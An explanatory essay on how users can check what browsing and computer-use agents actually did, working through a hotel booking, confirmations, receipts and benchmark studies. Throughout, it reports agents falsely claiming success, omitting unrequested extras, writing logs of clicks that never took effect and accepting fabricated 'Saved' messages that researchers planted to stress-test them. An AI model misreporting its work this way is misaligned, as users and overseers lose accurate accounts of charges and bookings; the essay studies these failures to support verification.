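# Checking what web-browsing and computer-use agents did: receipts, final states, records and step-by-step review

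## From a request to a change on a website's servers

Web-browsing and computer-use agents ("agents" for short) are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating websites and desktop software as a person would. They read the screen, click, type, and read the screen again. A user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through the pages on its own, often for dozens of steps, then reports back. Unlike a chatbot's answer, the result is a change somewhere else, such as a reservation, a charge on a card, or a new account setting. Since the user usually hasn't watched, how can they check whether the agent did the task correctly, and can they do so in less time than the task itself would have taken them?

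Several widely used products could act on websites in this way in the second half of 2026. They differ most in what they let the agent do with money. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent in ChatGPT Work runs a browser on a remote computer, works on sites where the user has signed in, and asks before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists booking travel accommodation among the uses of the agent in its Chrome browser, and makes users responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the agent in the Edge browser asks for supervision when it buys an item or books a reservation. Amazon's Buy for Me service purchases products from other brands' websites once the customer has confirmed the order details. Claude in Chrome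 can click and fill in forms, but it is not allowed to make purchases or financial transactions in any permission mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book one refundable hotel room for two adults, for two nights from 12 March, for at most $400 in total, with no extras. The correct result is exactly one such reservation, from 12 to 14 March, costing no more than $400 including taxes and fees, and no other purchases.

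### What happens when the agent clicks "Book"

The agent starts from a screenshot of the page, its accessibility tree (a text outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers maintain for screen-reading software), or both. The model behind the agent then chooses one action. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, each action is a short structured message, and a click includes the identifier of one element in the current tree. A mismatch can already arise at this step. The page may have changed since the screenshot, the total price may be further down the page, or the agent may pick the wrong one of two "Select" buttons for different rates.

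Next the browser carries out the click. Many clicks on a booking site change only the page in the browser's memory. Choosing 12 and 14 March in a pop-up calendar highlights the two days, but the site may keep using the old dates until someone presses "Apply". *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface components, includes some tasks that require this extra step. In one, the agent must set two filters on a table of invoices, not on the similar tables beside it, and the filters count only after the agent presses that table's own "Apply" button. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a run in which a click meant to avoid an unnecessary cookie consent registered but only opened the cookie options.

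Pressing "Book" is the commit step, the action that makes a transaction binding or hard to undo. The browser puts the form's contents into a request and sends it to the hotel site's server. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, documentation from a billing company, explains that a GET request reads data, while a POST request can change what the server stores. The browser normally sends a booking as a POST request. It contains the dates, codes for the room and the rate, the number of guests, and often the values of fields that the agent never touched. For example, if the page loaded with the travel insurance box ticked and the agent left it alone, the request includes the insurance.

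The server then checks whether the room is free, may have a payment company charge the card, and writes an entry into its database. The data on the service's own servers is called the backend state. If the entry does not exist, there is no reservation, whatever the page displays. The server may also refuse the request because the card fails or another guest has just taken the last room, or it may store the booking as provisional until the hotel accepts it.

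Finally, the server sends back a response, which the browser turns into a page. This step can fail after the server has saved the booking. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, from the payments company Stripe, describes cases where an operation succeeds but the program that requested it never gets the result. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* treats some intermittent failure as expected. The agent sees an error message or a page that does not finish loading, while the hotel has a booking. If the agent clicks "Book" again, the browser sends a second request, and the server may create a second booking. The usual protection, which Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains, is an idempotency key, a unique code sent with the first request and any repeat so that the server recognizes the repeat and returns the stored result. An agent working through the page normally cannot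 add such a key itself. It depends on the site's programmers having done so, and reloading the form may well produce a new key.

Reading the page that comes back can also go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI listed a known issue with its cloud browser in which the final screenshot could appear blank even though the task had completed. It advised users to review the linked source or result before retrying, since retrying a completed hotel booking, for example, could create a second one. After reading the final page, the agent summarizes what it found in a few sentences for the user.

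Some sites let agents skip part of the clicking. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes WebMCP, a proposed standard through which a website provides agents with ready-made tools, such as one for updating a shopping cart. Agents using these tools should misread the page less often. Changing the reservation still requires a request, a database entry and a response, each of which can fail as before.

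### How the booking can go wrong

For the hotel room, the main accidents along this path are these:

- wrong dates, because the calendar kept its old values or the site interpreted 12/3 as 3 December
- the wrong room type, such as a single room for two adults
- a non-refundable rate, which often sits beside the refundable one, costs less and differs by a line of small print
- added insurance, from a ticked box or an extra screen before payment
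- two bookings, after a lost response and a second click
- no booking, because the agent stopped one page short of the commit step or the server turned the request down

The total price can also be higher than expected. Two nights at $190 come to $380, but a 10% tax that appears only on the last page raises the total to $418. Google warns its users about similar mistakes: clicking the wrong button, completing a purchase without permission, putting the wrong quantity in a cart, and confirming that a task is done when it is not.

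Five of the six failures in the list leave a real booking, quite possibly with a real confirmation number, so checking only that a booking exists will catch just the sixth.

### Three questions in one

Checking whether an agent did a task correctly means checking three things: whether the requested change happened, whether anything else happened, and whether the agent did the task in a permitted way.

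The dates, the room and the rate belong to the first. The insurance and the second booking belong to the second, as would an unwanted newsletter subscription. These are side effects, meaning consequences of the run that the user did not ask for, whether or not the requested result came about. The third is separate because an agent can do something wrong on the way to the right result. For example, it might book the wrong room, notice, cancel it for a full refund and book the right one. *EgoUseBench* would pass this run because it scores the final state of the website and ignores errors that the agent has corrected. This is sensible for many tasks, but a user who told the agent to ask before paying has a fair complaint even if the room is perfect, and an agent that was forbidden to make purchases breaks that rule even if it buys the right thing.

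Researchers sometimes divide these questions differently. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each run an outcome label for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a process score for how well the agent executed the steps. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall can earn full process credit even though the user gets nothing. If the agent adds a warranty the user didn't request, the outcome is almost always labeled a failure. The outcome label therefore covers the first two questions together, while the process score mainly measures how well the agent executed the steps, not whether it had permission to take them.

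Keeping these questions separate helps a person checking a booking, because each calls for a different search. The person knows where to look for the requested change, but not for side effects. Rosset and colleagues point out that criteria written before a run cannot list every way it might go wrong, and they review the recording separately to look for side effects. Whether the agent kept to its permissions can depend on steps that left no trace in the account.

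### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions. One is the final state, which is the condition of all affected accounts, records and files after the run ends. Another is a service-side record, which is made by the merchant, bank or platform rather than the agent. A third is the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of what the agent saw and did during one run. Microsoft, for example, saves the screenshots with the conversation for up to 30 days so that the user can review the work.

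| Evidence | In the hotel example | Asserted or attested |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | "I booked the room for 12 to 14 March" | Asserted |
| A page or email after the action | The confirmation page; the hotel's email | Attested |
| The final state | A fresh look at the bookings list and the account | Attested |
| A service-side record | The hotel's reservation entry; the bank's entry for the charge | Attested |
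| The trajectory | Screenshots, clicks and the agent's notes | A mixture |

The labels in the last column come from *VeriCUA*, in which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a program to inspect what an agent has done and compared it with simpler automated judges. Asserted evidence is a statement by the agent about what it did or intended. Attested evidence is an observation of the state itself, such as reading a page or record after the action. In *VeriCUA*, asserted evidence can guide the program's search but cannot by itself establish that the agent has met a requirement.

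Whether a screenshot counts as asserted or attested evidence about a booking depends on when it was taken. One taken just before the agent clicks "Book", with the right dates in the form, is asserted, because it shows only what the agent was about to request. One taken after the click is attested, so the trajectory contains both kinds of evidence. If the agent's report mentions a confirmation email, the email remains an assertion until someone opens it.

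Other systems follow a similar rule. *OS-Themis* (2026) instructs its checking model to treat the agent's thoughts and actions as clarifying intent, not as proof. *StateAct* (2026) goes further and withholds the agent's account from the checker. The checker gets the user's instruction and access to the machine, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file that the agent created. In the hotel example, such evidence would be a "hotel booked" calendar entry that the agent wrote itself.

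*A Decade in a Day* (2026) gives good reason for the strictness. It reports an audit across six applications that found 581 runs in which the agent reported completion but the saved result failed verification. One of VeriCUA's cases closely resembles a double booking. The task called for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two other automated checkers passed the run, but checking the device's media store revealed the extra clips.

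Attested evidence can still be insufficient. Edited text on a screen is an observation of the state, but the text may be unsaved. A confirmation page can show the right hotel and dates without showing whether the rate is refundable. The label records where evidence comes from, so someone still has to check whether the evidence settles the question.

### Wrong verdicts and the price of a check

A check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a failed run judged successful, and a false rejection is a successful run judged failed. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. In the hotel example, the user may not discover a false acceptance until they reach the reception desk on 12 March. A false rejection can also cause harm, even though it seems safer, because it may lead the user to book a second room.

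Verification time is the time a person spends checking whether the run was correct. It includes signing in and finding the right page, but not time a machine spends working on its own. Checking is quick if it takes clearly less time than doing the task by hand. If booking the room by hand takes twelve minutes, a one-minute look at the bookings list is quick, but ten minutes of scrolling through screenshots is not.

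A person checking a run may have to scroll through its screenshots. Rosset and colleagues describe recorded runs as long, visually rich and ambiguous, with failures that may appear only briefly in one screenshot deep inside the run, which makes the runs difficult and expensive for people to judge. Software can also make a change easy to make but awkward to inspect. *A Decade in a Day* gives the example of a mapping program that has a command to set a symbol's angle but none to read it back. Reading only the agent's closing message takes five seconds, but the important measure of that check is how often it leads people to accept failed runs.

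## The agent's own account of what it did

"Done, your room is booked" is the cheapest evidence a user gets, and usually the first. It is asserted evidence, and four different errors can hide behind it:

- a false claim of completion: the agent stopped on the payment page, so there is no booking
- an omission: the booking exists, but the message leaves out the travel insurance that came with it
- a misread page: the site displayed "Request received, the hotel will reply within 24 hours", and the agent took this for a confirmation
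- a wrongly recorded action: the agent's log lists a step, such as unticking the insurance box, that had no effect or a different effect

These four problems call for different checks. Checking the bookings list exposes a false claim of completion, and probably a misread page too, if the list marks the booking as pending. An omission is harder to find because the message contains no sign of it. A wrongly recorded action is the most awkward, because the error is in the log that a careful user would open to check the message.

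### When the log is wrong

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people supervise Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research. In one case, the task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into the cart, and a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

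Such an entry could arise because the agent describes its action before the page has reacted. Suppose the agent decides to add the fries. The model chooses a button to click and writes a short description, such as "adding fries to the cart". If the site wants the customer to pick a size first, or drops the click because the page is still loading, the log entry looks the same as it would after a successful click. The agent may then base its closing message on the same entries, so agreement between the message and the log is very weak evidence that the fries were added. The user can find out by looking at the cart after the click.

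Ordinary actions can have no effect. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) gives the examples of scrolling down at the bottom of a page, clicking the name of a form field instead of the field itself, and typing before activating the field. If an agent types "14 March" without activating the checkout date field, its log could show the right date while the form still has the old one.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites, which were deliberately altered so that actions did not always have their usual effect. In one version of the sites, clicks and text entries failed at random with a probability of 0.35. In another, certain items needed a double click, which the site did not mention, and a single click only selected them. The best model, o4-mini, passed 61.4% of the checkpoints on the unaltered sites, 54.0% with random failures and 33.7% with the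 hidden double-click rule. Human testers passed every checkpoint in all versions. The agents had much more trouble with clicks that did something unexpected than with random failures, though the two disruptions aren't quite comparable, since a second try often gets past a random failure. These models are also older than the ones in use in late 2026.

### From a claim to a probability

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to work out how much more likely success is once an agent has claimed it. The study ran two agents on 361 of the 369 computer tasks in the *OSWorld* benchmark, leaving out eight that needed a login the researchers didn't have. A script checks the result of each task, for example by opening the saved file, so the verdict does not depend on the agent's report. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus in three roles: one screened out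 impossible tasks, one planned, and one operated the computer for up to 100 steps. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is a small open model and had the same step limit.

The stronger system failed 71 tasks. It ended 64 of them by claiming success, ran out of steps in six, and hit a content filter in one. It never used the command it had for reporting failure.

| | Stronger system | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
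| Successful runs | 290 of 361 | 113 of 361 |
| Runs ending in a success claim | 331 | 214 |
| True claims | 267 | 96 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| Chance of success before reading the message | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Chance of success after reading a success claim | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Runs counted as admitting failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger system succeeded in 80.3% of all its runs and in 80.7% (267/331) of the runs where it claimed success. A success claim therefore raises the estimated chance that a run succeeded by less than half a percentage point.

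By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after a claim equal the odds before it multiplied by the share of successful runs that end in a claim divided by the share of failed runs that do. For the stronger system, these shares are 267/290 (92.1%) and 64/71 (90.1%). Their ratio is 1.02, so a claim barely raises the odds, from 4.08 to 4.17. For the weaker agent, the shares are 96/113 (85.0%) and 118/248 (47.6%), a ratio of 1.79. Its claims are false more often than not, but they are more informative because it makes them much less often when it has failed than when it has succeeded.

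The length of the run was a better guide than the message to whether the agent's claim was right. The stronger system's claims were right 88% of the time when it made them within ten steps and 41% of the time when it made them after fifty steps.

The contrast between the weaker agent's 142 admissions of failure and the stronger system's none should be read with care. The weaker agent claimed success in 214 runs and reached the step limit in 147, which add up to the total of 361 tasks. Most of its "admissions" therefore probably came from runs that had used up their steps, which is not quite the same as telling the user that it failed. The stronger system's instructions reserved the failure command for unrecoverable errors, and its screening stage refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before work began. Most of the tasks were also desktop tasks, and only 46 of the 361 were in the browser category.

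Other agents also report success on tasks they failed. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in graphical interfaces, the tested system reported success in 111 of its 125 failures (89%). *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested six text-based agents on web tasks. Four of them declared 99–100% of the deliberately obstructed runs finished, but 54–85% of the runs they declared finished had failed.

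*CodeActionBench* (2026), which has agents write programs to control robots, provides contrary evidence. When an agent ends an attempt, it is supposed to state in a separate field whether it succeeded. Three configurations wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Asking agents explicitly whether they succeeded may well produce more honest reports than treating "done" as the normal way to stop, although some attempts ended without any claim, and moving objects with a robot arm is very different from booking a room.

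Kumar and colleagues ignore the agent's report and monitor its behavior instead. Their monitor, CURA, tracks signals such as how much text the model produces, phrases like "not working" in its notes, and how much the screen changes. It adds up departures from normal behavior and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, which they set using successful runs to limit false alarms. At one setting, the alarm went off in 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful ones. CURA is less useful for checking a booking. It caught only 22% of failures in the browser category, because those it missed tended to be short, smooth runs that ended in a confident wrong claim.

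### Omissions and reports of progress

In a study outside the web, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a code repository or a set of mathematical proofs. They then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened. They leniently counted a file as touched if the record contained even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 19.6% it disclosed the gap.

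The models differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about the gap, but made a false claim in 59.0%. A check that looked only for false statements would therefore make Grok-4.6 seem fairly honest. In runs with false claims, the models missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. Smyth and colleagues built long, demanding scenarios partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates are not a good guide to a twelve-minute booking. The omissions matter more here than the exact percentages, because an agent can write a report that is entirely true and still leave out the insurance.

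*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary programming sessions instead of constructed tests. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate collection of cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, the most common problem was overstated success (69.3%). Another category, misreported observations, corresponds to a browsing agent misreading a web page.

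An agent can also be wrong about how far it has got. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models tag every message in simulated customer-service conversations with the task's current stage, again with no websites to operate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion, but only 5.8–11.5% of the time in between, usually because they named a stage that was already over. Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were right 74–100% of the time in the middle of a task but only 48–64% of the time once it was complete. All their wrong tags at that point named an earlier stage. (For GPT-6 Astra, this holds only after removing extra formatting around its replies.) The models may have made these errors partly because they took "completed" to mean that the customer's problem had gone away, rather than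 that the last change had gone through.

In a hotel booking, an agent making that error would say "I'm still working on it" after the server had made the reservation. The opposite error, falsely reporting completion, also depends on circumstances. When Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed in scripted tasks and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. An agent whose booking still needs the hotel's approval is in a somewhat similar position, and might report that the whole job is done when only its own part is.

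### Can a user trust a more capable agent's report more?

It seems natural that a better agent would give a better report. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A more capable agent completes more of its tasks.
2. So a larger share of its success claims are true.
3. A more capable agent more often notices when something has gone wrong.
4. An agent that notices a failure reports it.
5. So the user can rely on its reports and check less.

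Kumar and colleagues' results support the claims about completed tasks and true reports. The stronger system succeeded in 80.3% of runs and its reports were true 80.7% of the time, compared with 31.3% and 44.9% for the weaker system. But reporting "done" after every run of the stronger system would have been correct 80.3% of the time, so nearly all the apparent reliability of its reports comes from how often it succeeded.

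The stronger system often noticed trouble, but it is less certain whether it notices its failures better. Its notes contained phrases such as "try again" or "not working" in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Part of that gap is because failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average. In one browser task, the system wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", declared the task done and scored zero.

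The argument fails because an agent can notice a problem and still not report it. Seven impossible tasks got past the screening stage, and all seven ended in a false claim of success. In four of them, the model operating the computer correctly noted that the task was impossible, then deferred to the screening stage as its instructions required. Different instructions might prevent some of these false claims. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in simulated physical environments, suggests that models that falsely reported success before making any progress may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to exit. Its test could not distinguish between these explanations. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. They found that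 within the two model families they compared, greater capability made no difference to how often an agent with an incomplete review gave a misleading report.

A user who accepted every success claim would wrongly accept 64 runs from the stronger system and 118 from the weaker one, so someone who never checks is better off with the stronger system. But the stronger system's reports give almost no help to a user choosing which runs to check. Checking only the runs without a success claim would uncover just 7 of its 71 failures, compared with 130 of the weaker system's 248. These are two quite different systems in one study, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others. I think a good track record can justify fewer checks, and a confident message adds very little to that justification.

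### What a report is still good for

A checker can use the agent's report to decide what to check. "Done, your room is booked" is little help with this. "Booked at the Hotel Miramar, 12 to 14 March, two adults, flexible rate, $396 including tax, no extras, confirmation number 48213" gives the user a list of details to compare with the hotel's page, and each comparison takes a few seconds. The user may spot a mistake at once, for example if the page shows a total of $418 or a non-refundable rate.

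Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that checks coding reports in roughly this way. It splits a report into checkable claims and compares each with the records of the work. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points more than asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. The method depends on records that contain results as well as intentions. In the pizza case, comparing the claim "three items added" with a log entry that said the same would not have revealed the error.

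It makes sense, then, to ask the agent in advance to report the dates, the room, the rate, the total, any extras, the confirmation number and anything it could not do. The agent may still leave out an extra such as the insurance, but once it has been asked to list extras, leaving one out implies that it wasn't added, and the user can check that. If the agent reports that the booking failed, it is worth checking the bookings list too, because the booking may have gone through and only the server's response been lost.

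## Confirmation pages, emails and receipts

To check the details in an agent's report, the user needs something from another party to compare them with. The closest at hand is usually a confirmation, a statement by the service that it received or accepted a request with certain contents. It may be a green "Saved" message, a page headed "Thank you for your booking", an email or a receipt. Because the service writes the confirmation, a user who looks at it directly does not have to rely on the agent's account of what it clicked.

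A genuine confirmation can show that a request arrived and that the service recorded it with a particular reference, dates and price, but not that the user wanted those terms. A hotel's server receives only what is in the booking form, so if the agent enters 19 March by mistake, the hotel will send an accurate email about 19 March. The email also can't show that the agent ordered nothing else, or guarantee that the hotel will have a room ready.

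*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, which introduced the BreakingWeb benchmark, describes a purchase of this kind. The task was to order the best-value item among five-star home and kitchen products costing $50 to $100, in a shop where the researchers had added several near-identical five-star products. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the list by rating, took the first result without comparing it with the ones next to it, and bought the wrong product. An order confirmation would have correctly named the product it bought, so a reviewer would have needed the task and the product list to find the mistake.

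### The hotel receipt, line by line

Suppose the hotel's email for booking 48213 contains the lines in the first column below. The user compares each one with the original request.

| Line on the receipt | Errors the comparison exposes | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival 12/03, departure 14/03 | Wrong dates, wrong number of nights | The wrong year, if the receipt omits it |
| 1 standard double room | A single room, or two rooms in one order | A second booking with its own receipt |
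| 2 guests | A booking for one person | One adult and one child instead of two adults |
| Saver rate | None, from the name alone | A non-refundable rate, or a cancellation deadline that has nearly passed |
| Room $360, tax $36, total $396 | A total above $400 | Fees that the hotel collects at the desk |
| No further items | Insurance on the same bill | Insurance that another company sold and billed separately |

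The departure date, 14/03, must be 14 March because there is no fourteenth month, so the arrival date, 12/03, is 12 March rather than 3 December. If the site had booked two nights from 3 December, it would have printed 12/03 and 12/05.

The rate is a bigger problem. "Saver" suggests a cheaper room with stricter terms, but the hotel may use the name for a refundable rate, so the user has to find the cancellation terms, which may be further down the email or behind a link. If the user asked for a refundable room because the trip might be cancelled, these terms are the detail most worth an extra half minute to check.

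A reviewer can't detect a double booking from one receipt, because each of the two receipts is correct. Searching the inbox for the hotel's name will often turn up the second email. A missing receipt is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have booked the room, or the email may be late, in the spam folder, or sent to an old address stored in the account.

This check should take a minute or two, compared with twelve minutes to book the room by hand. It will almost certainly reveal wrong dates or a wrong room type. It may also reveal a non-refundable rate or added insurance, depending on how much detail the hotel included.

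### What it takes for each kind to be wrong

Confirmations differ in how easily they can appear without a booking behind them. From weakest to strongest, the usual order is:

1. **A "Saved" message.** Code in the page displays it when the server's reply looks like a success, and some sites display it before any reply has arrived. One misleading reply, or one line of overeager code, is enough to make it wrong.
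2. **A confirmation page.** It contains more detail, but the browser may have copied the dates and names from the form it just sent. In that case the page can look right even though the server stored something else or nothing.
3. **A reference number.** The server normally creates one when it makes an entry in its database. For the number to mislead, it has to belong to something less than a booking, such as a request that the hotel has yet to answer, or the site has to display a placeholder.
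4. **An email.** A separate program usually sends it after the server has processed the order, so a fault in the browser is very unlikely to produce one. It misleads if the service sends it on receiving the request and only later decides whether to accept.
5. **An itemized receipt.** To print one, the seller has to have worked out what it is charging for. A receipt for a booking that doesn't exist would need an error in the seller's billing as well as in its reservations.

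This ranking is a rule of thumb, because sites build these records differently. A small hotel's "receipt" may be the confirmation page in another layout. The ranking is also only about whether the service has a booking. A bare reference number is harder to get by accident than a confirmation page, but it doesn't include the dates or price, so the user needs both.

### The end-to-end argument

Engineers faced a similar problem when they built the first computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk, sends it across the network in packets, reassembles it at B and writes it to B's disk. Even if the network is extremely reliable, a disk fault, a software bug or a crash at either end can still ruin the copy.

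Their remedy was a check that covers the whole transfer. After the transfer, B reads the stored copy back from its own disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly change if the file's contents change. B sends this number to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The program treats the file as transferred only if the two match. They called the general principle the end-to-end argument. It holds that only the applications at the two ends have enough information to make sure that the job is complete and correct.

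The same reasoning applies to messages that ask another computer to do something. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. These acknowledgements were never very helpful to applications, because "all manner of disaster might have struck after message delivery". The sender needs a reply showing whether the other computer acted on the message, and only the program that was supposed to act can provide it. Saltzer and colleagues phrased this reply as "I did it" or "I didn't".

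"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at M.I.T. in which checks along the way created false confidence. One network checked every packet as it traveled from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed that their data was safe. But the network did not check data while it sat inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Many of an operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly, and it corrupted some of them. Their owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

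In the hotel example, the website's success code resembles the ARPANET's acknowledgement. It shows that some program at the other end handled the message, but the reservation program may have failed afterwards, or the booking site may have passed the request to the hotel's own system, which rejected it. The hotel has to provide the room, so its confirmation is the closest to "I did it". If the agent booked through an intermediary, an email from the hotel is better evidence than one from the intermediary.

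In the file transfer, A compares the returned checksum with that of the original file. The equivalent here is to compare the receipt with the user's original request. Comparing it with the agent's summary instead would not check whether the agent turned the request into the right form values. If the agent misunderstood the request, its summary and the receipt can match and both be wrong.

Saltzer and colleagues still saw a use for checks along the way. If a network loses many packets, catching the losses early saves a great deal of repeated work. An agent can use a "Saved" message in the same way, though the message can't replace the check at the end. If the message doesn't appear, something may be wrong, and the agent can look into it before going on.

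### What agents do with a false success message

BreakingWeb tested whether agents make that final check. Researchers at Duke University and Amazon built seven working imitations of websites, including Gmail, Amazon and Booking, and wrote 519 tasks for them. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a deliberate complication. The instruction, starting data and standard for success were the same both times.

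A program scored each run by comparing the server's data before and after, so neither the agent's report nor the page's messages counted. It checked obligations (the changes the task requires) and invariants (the things that must stay the same). One task was to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marked only four got partial credit but failed, and one that marked all five plus an unrelated message also failed because it had broken an invariant.

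The complications had to leave the task possible and include visible signs that something was wrong. In one family, called "fabricated success" in the study, the site intercepted the agent's request before the server could act on it and sent back a reply that looked like success. Some of these replies also made the page display a green "Saved" banner. The replies could also contain an identifier for an item that did not exist, which is a good reason not to rely on a reference number that only the page has displayed. After a set number of false replies, the site let requests through normally, so an agent could recover by checking the result and trying again. For example, an agent that had tried to add a product to the cart could open the cart, see that the product was missing and add it again.

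The six agents that read pages as text failed 354 of 504 runs with this complication, or 70%. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In a task on the imitation Amazon site, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false reply and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same return correctly on the normal site. The agents had standing instructions to verify that a task was complete before reporting back, so such an instruction evidently isn't enough by itself.

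Some of the 354 runs would have failed anyway. Across all 519 tasks, the six agents passed between 33% and 72% on the normal sites, and many tasks with a false success message also contained other difficulties, such as near-identical products. A smaller comparison in the study separates these effects better. The pass rate dropped by 51.5 percentage points on tasks where the only complication was a silent failure to save, and by 4.8 points on tasks where the only complication was lookalike items. The two groups contained different tasks, so the researchers do not treat this as proof of cause. They also tested three agents with zero to three false replies, and the pass rate fell with each added reply. Both results suggest that the false replies caused many of the failures.

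The study also classified the text-based agents' failures across every kind of complication. In 75% of the 1,841 failed runs that it could classify (77% on the imitation Booking site), the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. This category covers premature endings in general, including agents that bought a lookalike product and agents that believed a false "Saved" message. In another 18% of the failures, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone, so a confirmation of the requested change would have been true.

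In runs with a complication, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared the task finished only about 65% of the time, while the other four agents almost always did. This did not make their declarations more accurate. Of the runs they declared finished, 55% and 58% had failed, about the same as for the two Gemini agents (54% and 57%).

People coped much better. On a subset of 140 tasks, human testers passed 76.4% on the normal sites and 66.4% with the complications on their first attempt, and their median time rose from 76 seconds to 82. Where the complication mainly called for checking the result, they passed 85% of tasks, compared with 20–41% for the six agents on the full set. That human figure comes from a small number of tasks, and the testers were research collaborators, who may well have been more alert to tricks than ordinary users. Even so, the small increase in time suggests that a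 second look at the page takes a person very little time.

All these rates come from sites that the researchers had made to misbehave, so they show how agents respond to a false confirmation but not how often real sites produce one. If a booking site wrongly reported success once in 1,000 bookings, and agents then failed 70% of the time, only seven bookings in 10,000 would go wrong this way. Agents are likely to spoil far more by choosing the wrong rate or date. The models also date from the spring of 2026 or slightly earlier, and newer ones may check more carefully. For now, a user who has a reason to doubt a confirmation, such as an error message just before it, shouldn't assume that the agent looked into it.

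### Received or accepted

Even when a site works as designed, its confirmation can commit the seller to less than the user thinks. Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) requires an online seller to acknowledge receipt of a consumer's order electronically and without undue delay, but not to state whether it accepts the order. The acknowledgement counts as received once the buyer can access it, so an unread email in the buyer's inbox is enough.

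Article 11 also requires sellers to give buyers a way to find and correct input errors before they place an order. On many sites this is the review page just before payment, a sensible place for the agent to compare the dates, rate and total with the request. A screenshot of that page shows what the agent was about to order, so it cannot replace the confirmation. Another article of the European Union directive requires sellers to provide their contract terms in a form that the buyer can store and reproduce, so the user can ask the agent to save the "Saver" rate's cancellation terms along with the receipt.

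Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025) for its British site explicitly distinguishes acknowledging an order from accepting it. For products that Amazon itself sells, the customer's order is an offer to buy. Amazon then sends an Order Confirmation E-mail, which "does not confirm acceptance of your offer". Amazon accepts only when it dispatches the product and sends a second email to say so. If it dispatches an order in several packages, each dispatch creates a separate contract for the products in that package.

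Until dispatch, either side can back out in some circumstances. The customer can cancel at no cost, with exceptions such as downloads that have already begun. If a product turns out to be unavailable, Amazon informs the customer and doesn't charge for it. If the correct price is higher than the one on the website, Amazon may cancel the order or ask whether the customer still wants the product. An agent that reports "order confirmed" after the first email is repeating Amazon's name for the message, but the user could easily think the purchase is final.

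Sellers have good reason to word these emails carefully. When Amazon's British site mistakenly listed an iPaq handheld computer at £7.32, Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, ordered one and soon received an email confirming the purchase details. The email did not make clear whether it acknowledged the order or accepted it, and it explained how to cancel "this contract". Out-Law thought this wording could have put Amazon at legal risk, because if the email amounted to acceptance, customers could probably have held the company to the price. It advised online shops to write automated replies that only acknowledge the order and do not imply a contract.

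The British regulation *Placing of the order*, which contains the same duty to acknowledge orders, allows a seller in certain circumstances to acknowledge an order by providing the service the customer has paid for, without sending a message. An agent that waited for an email after such a purchase might wrongly conclude that the order had failed and place it again.

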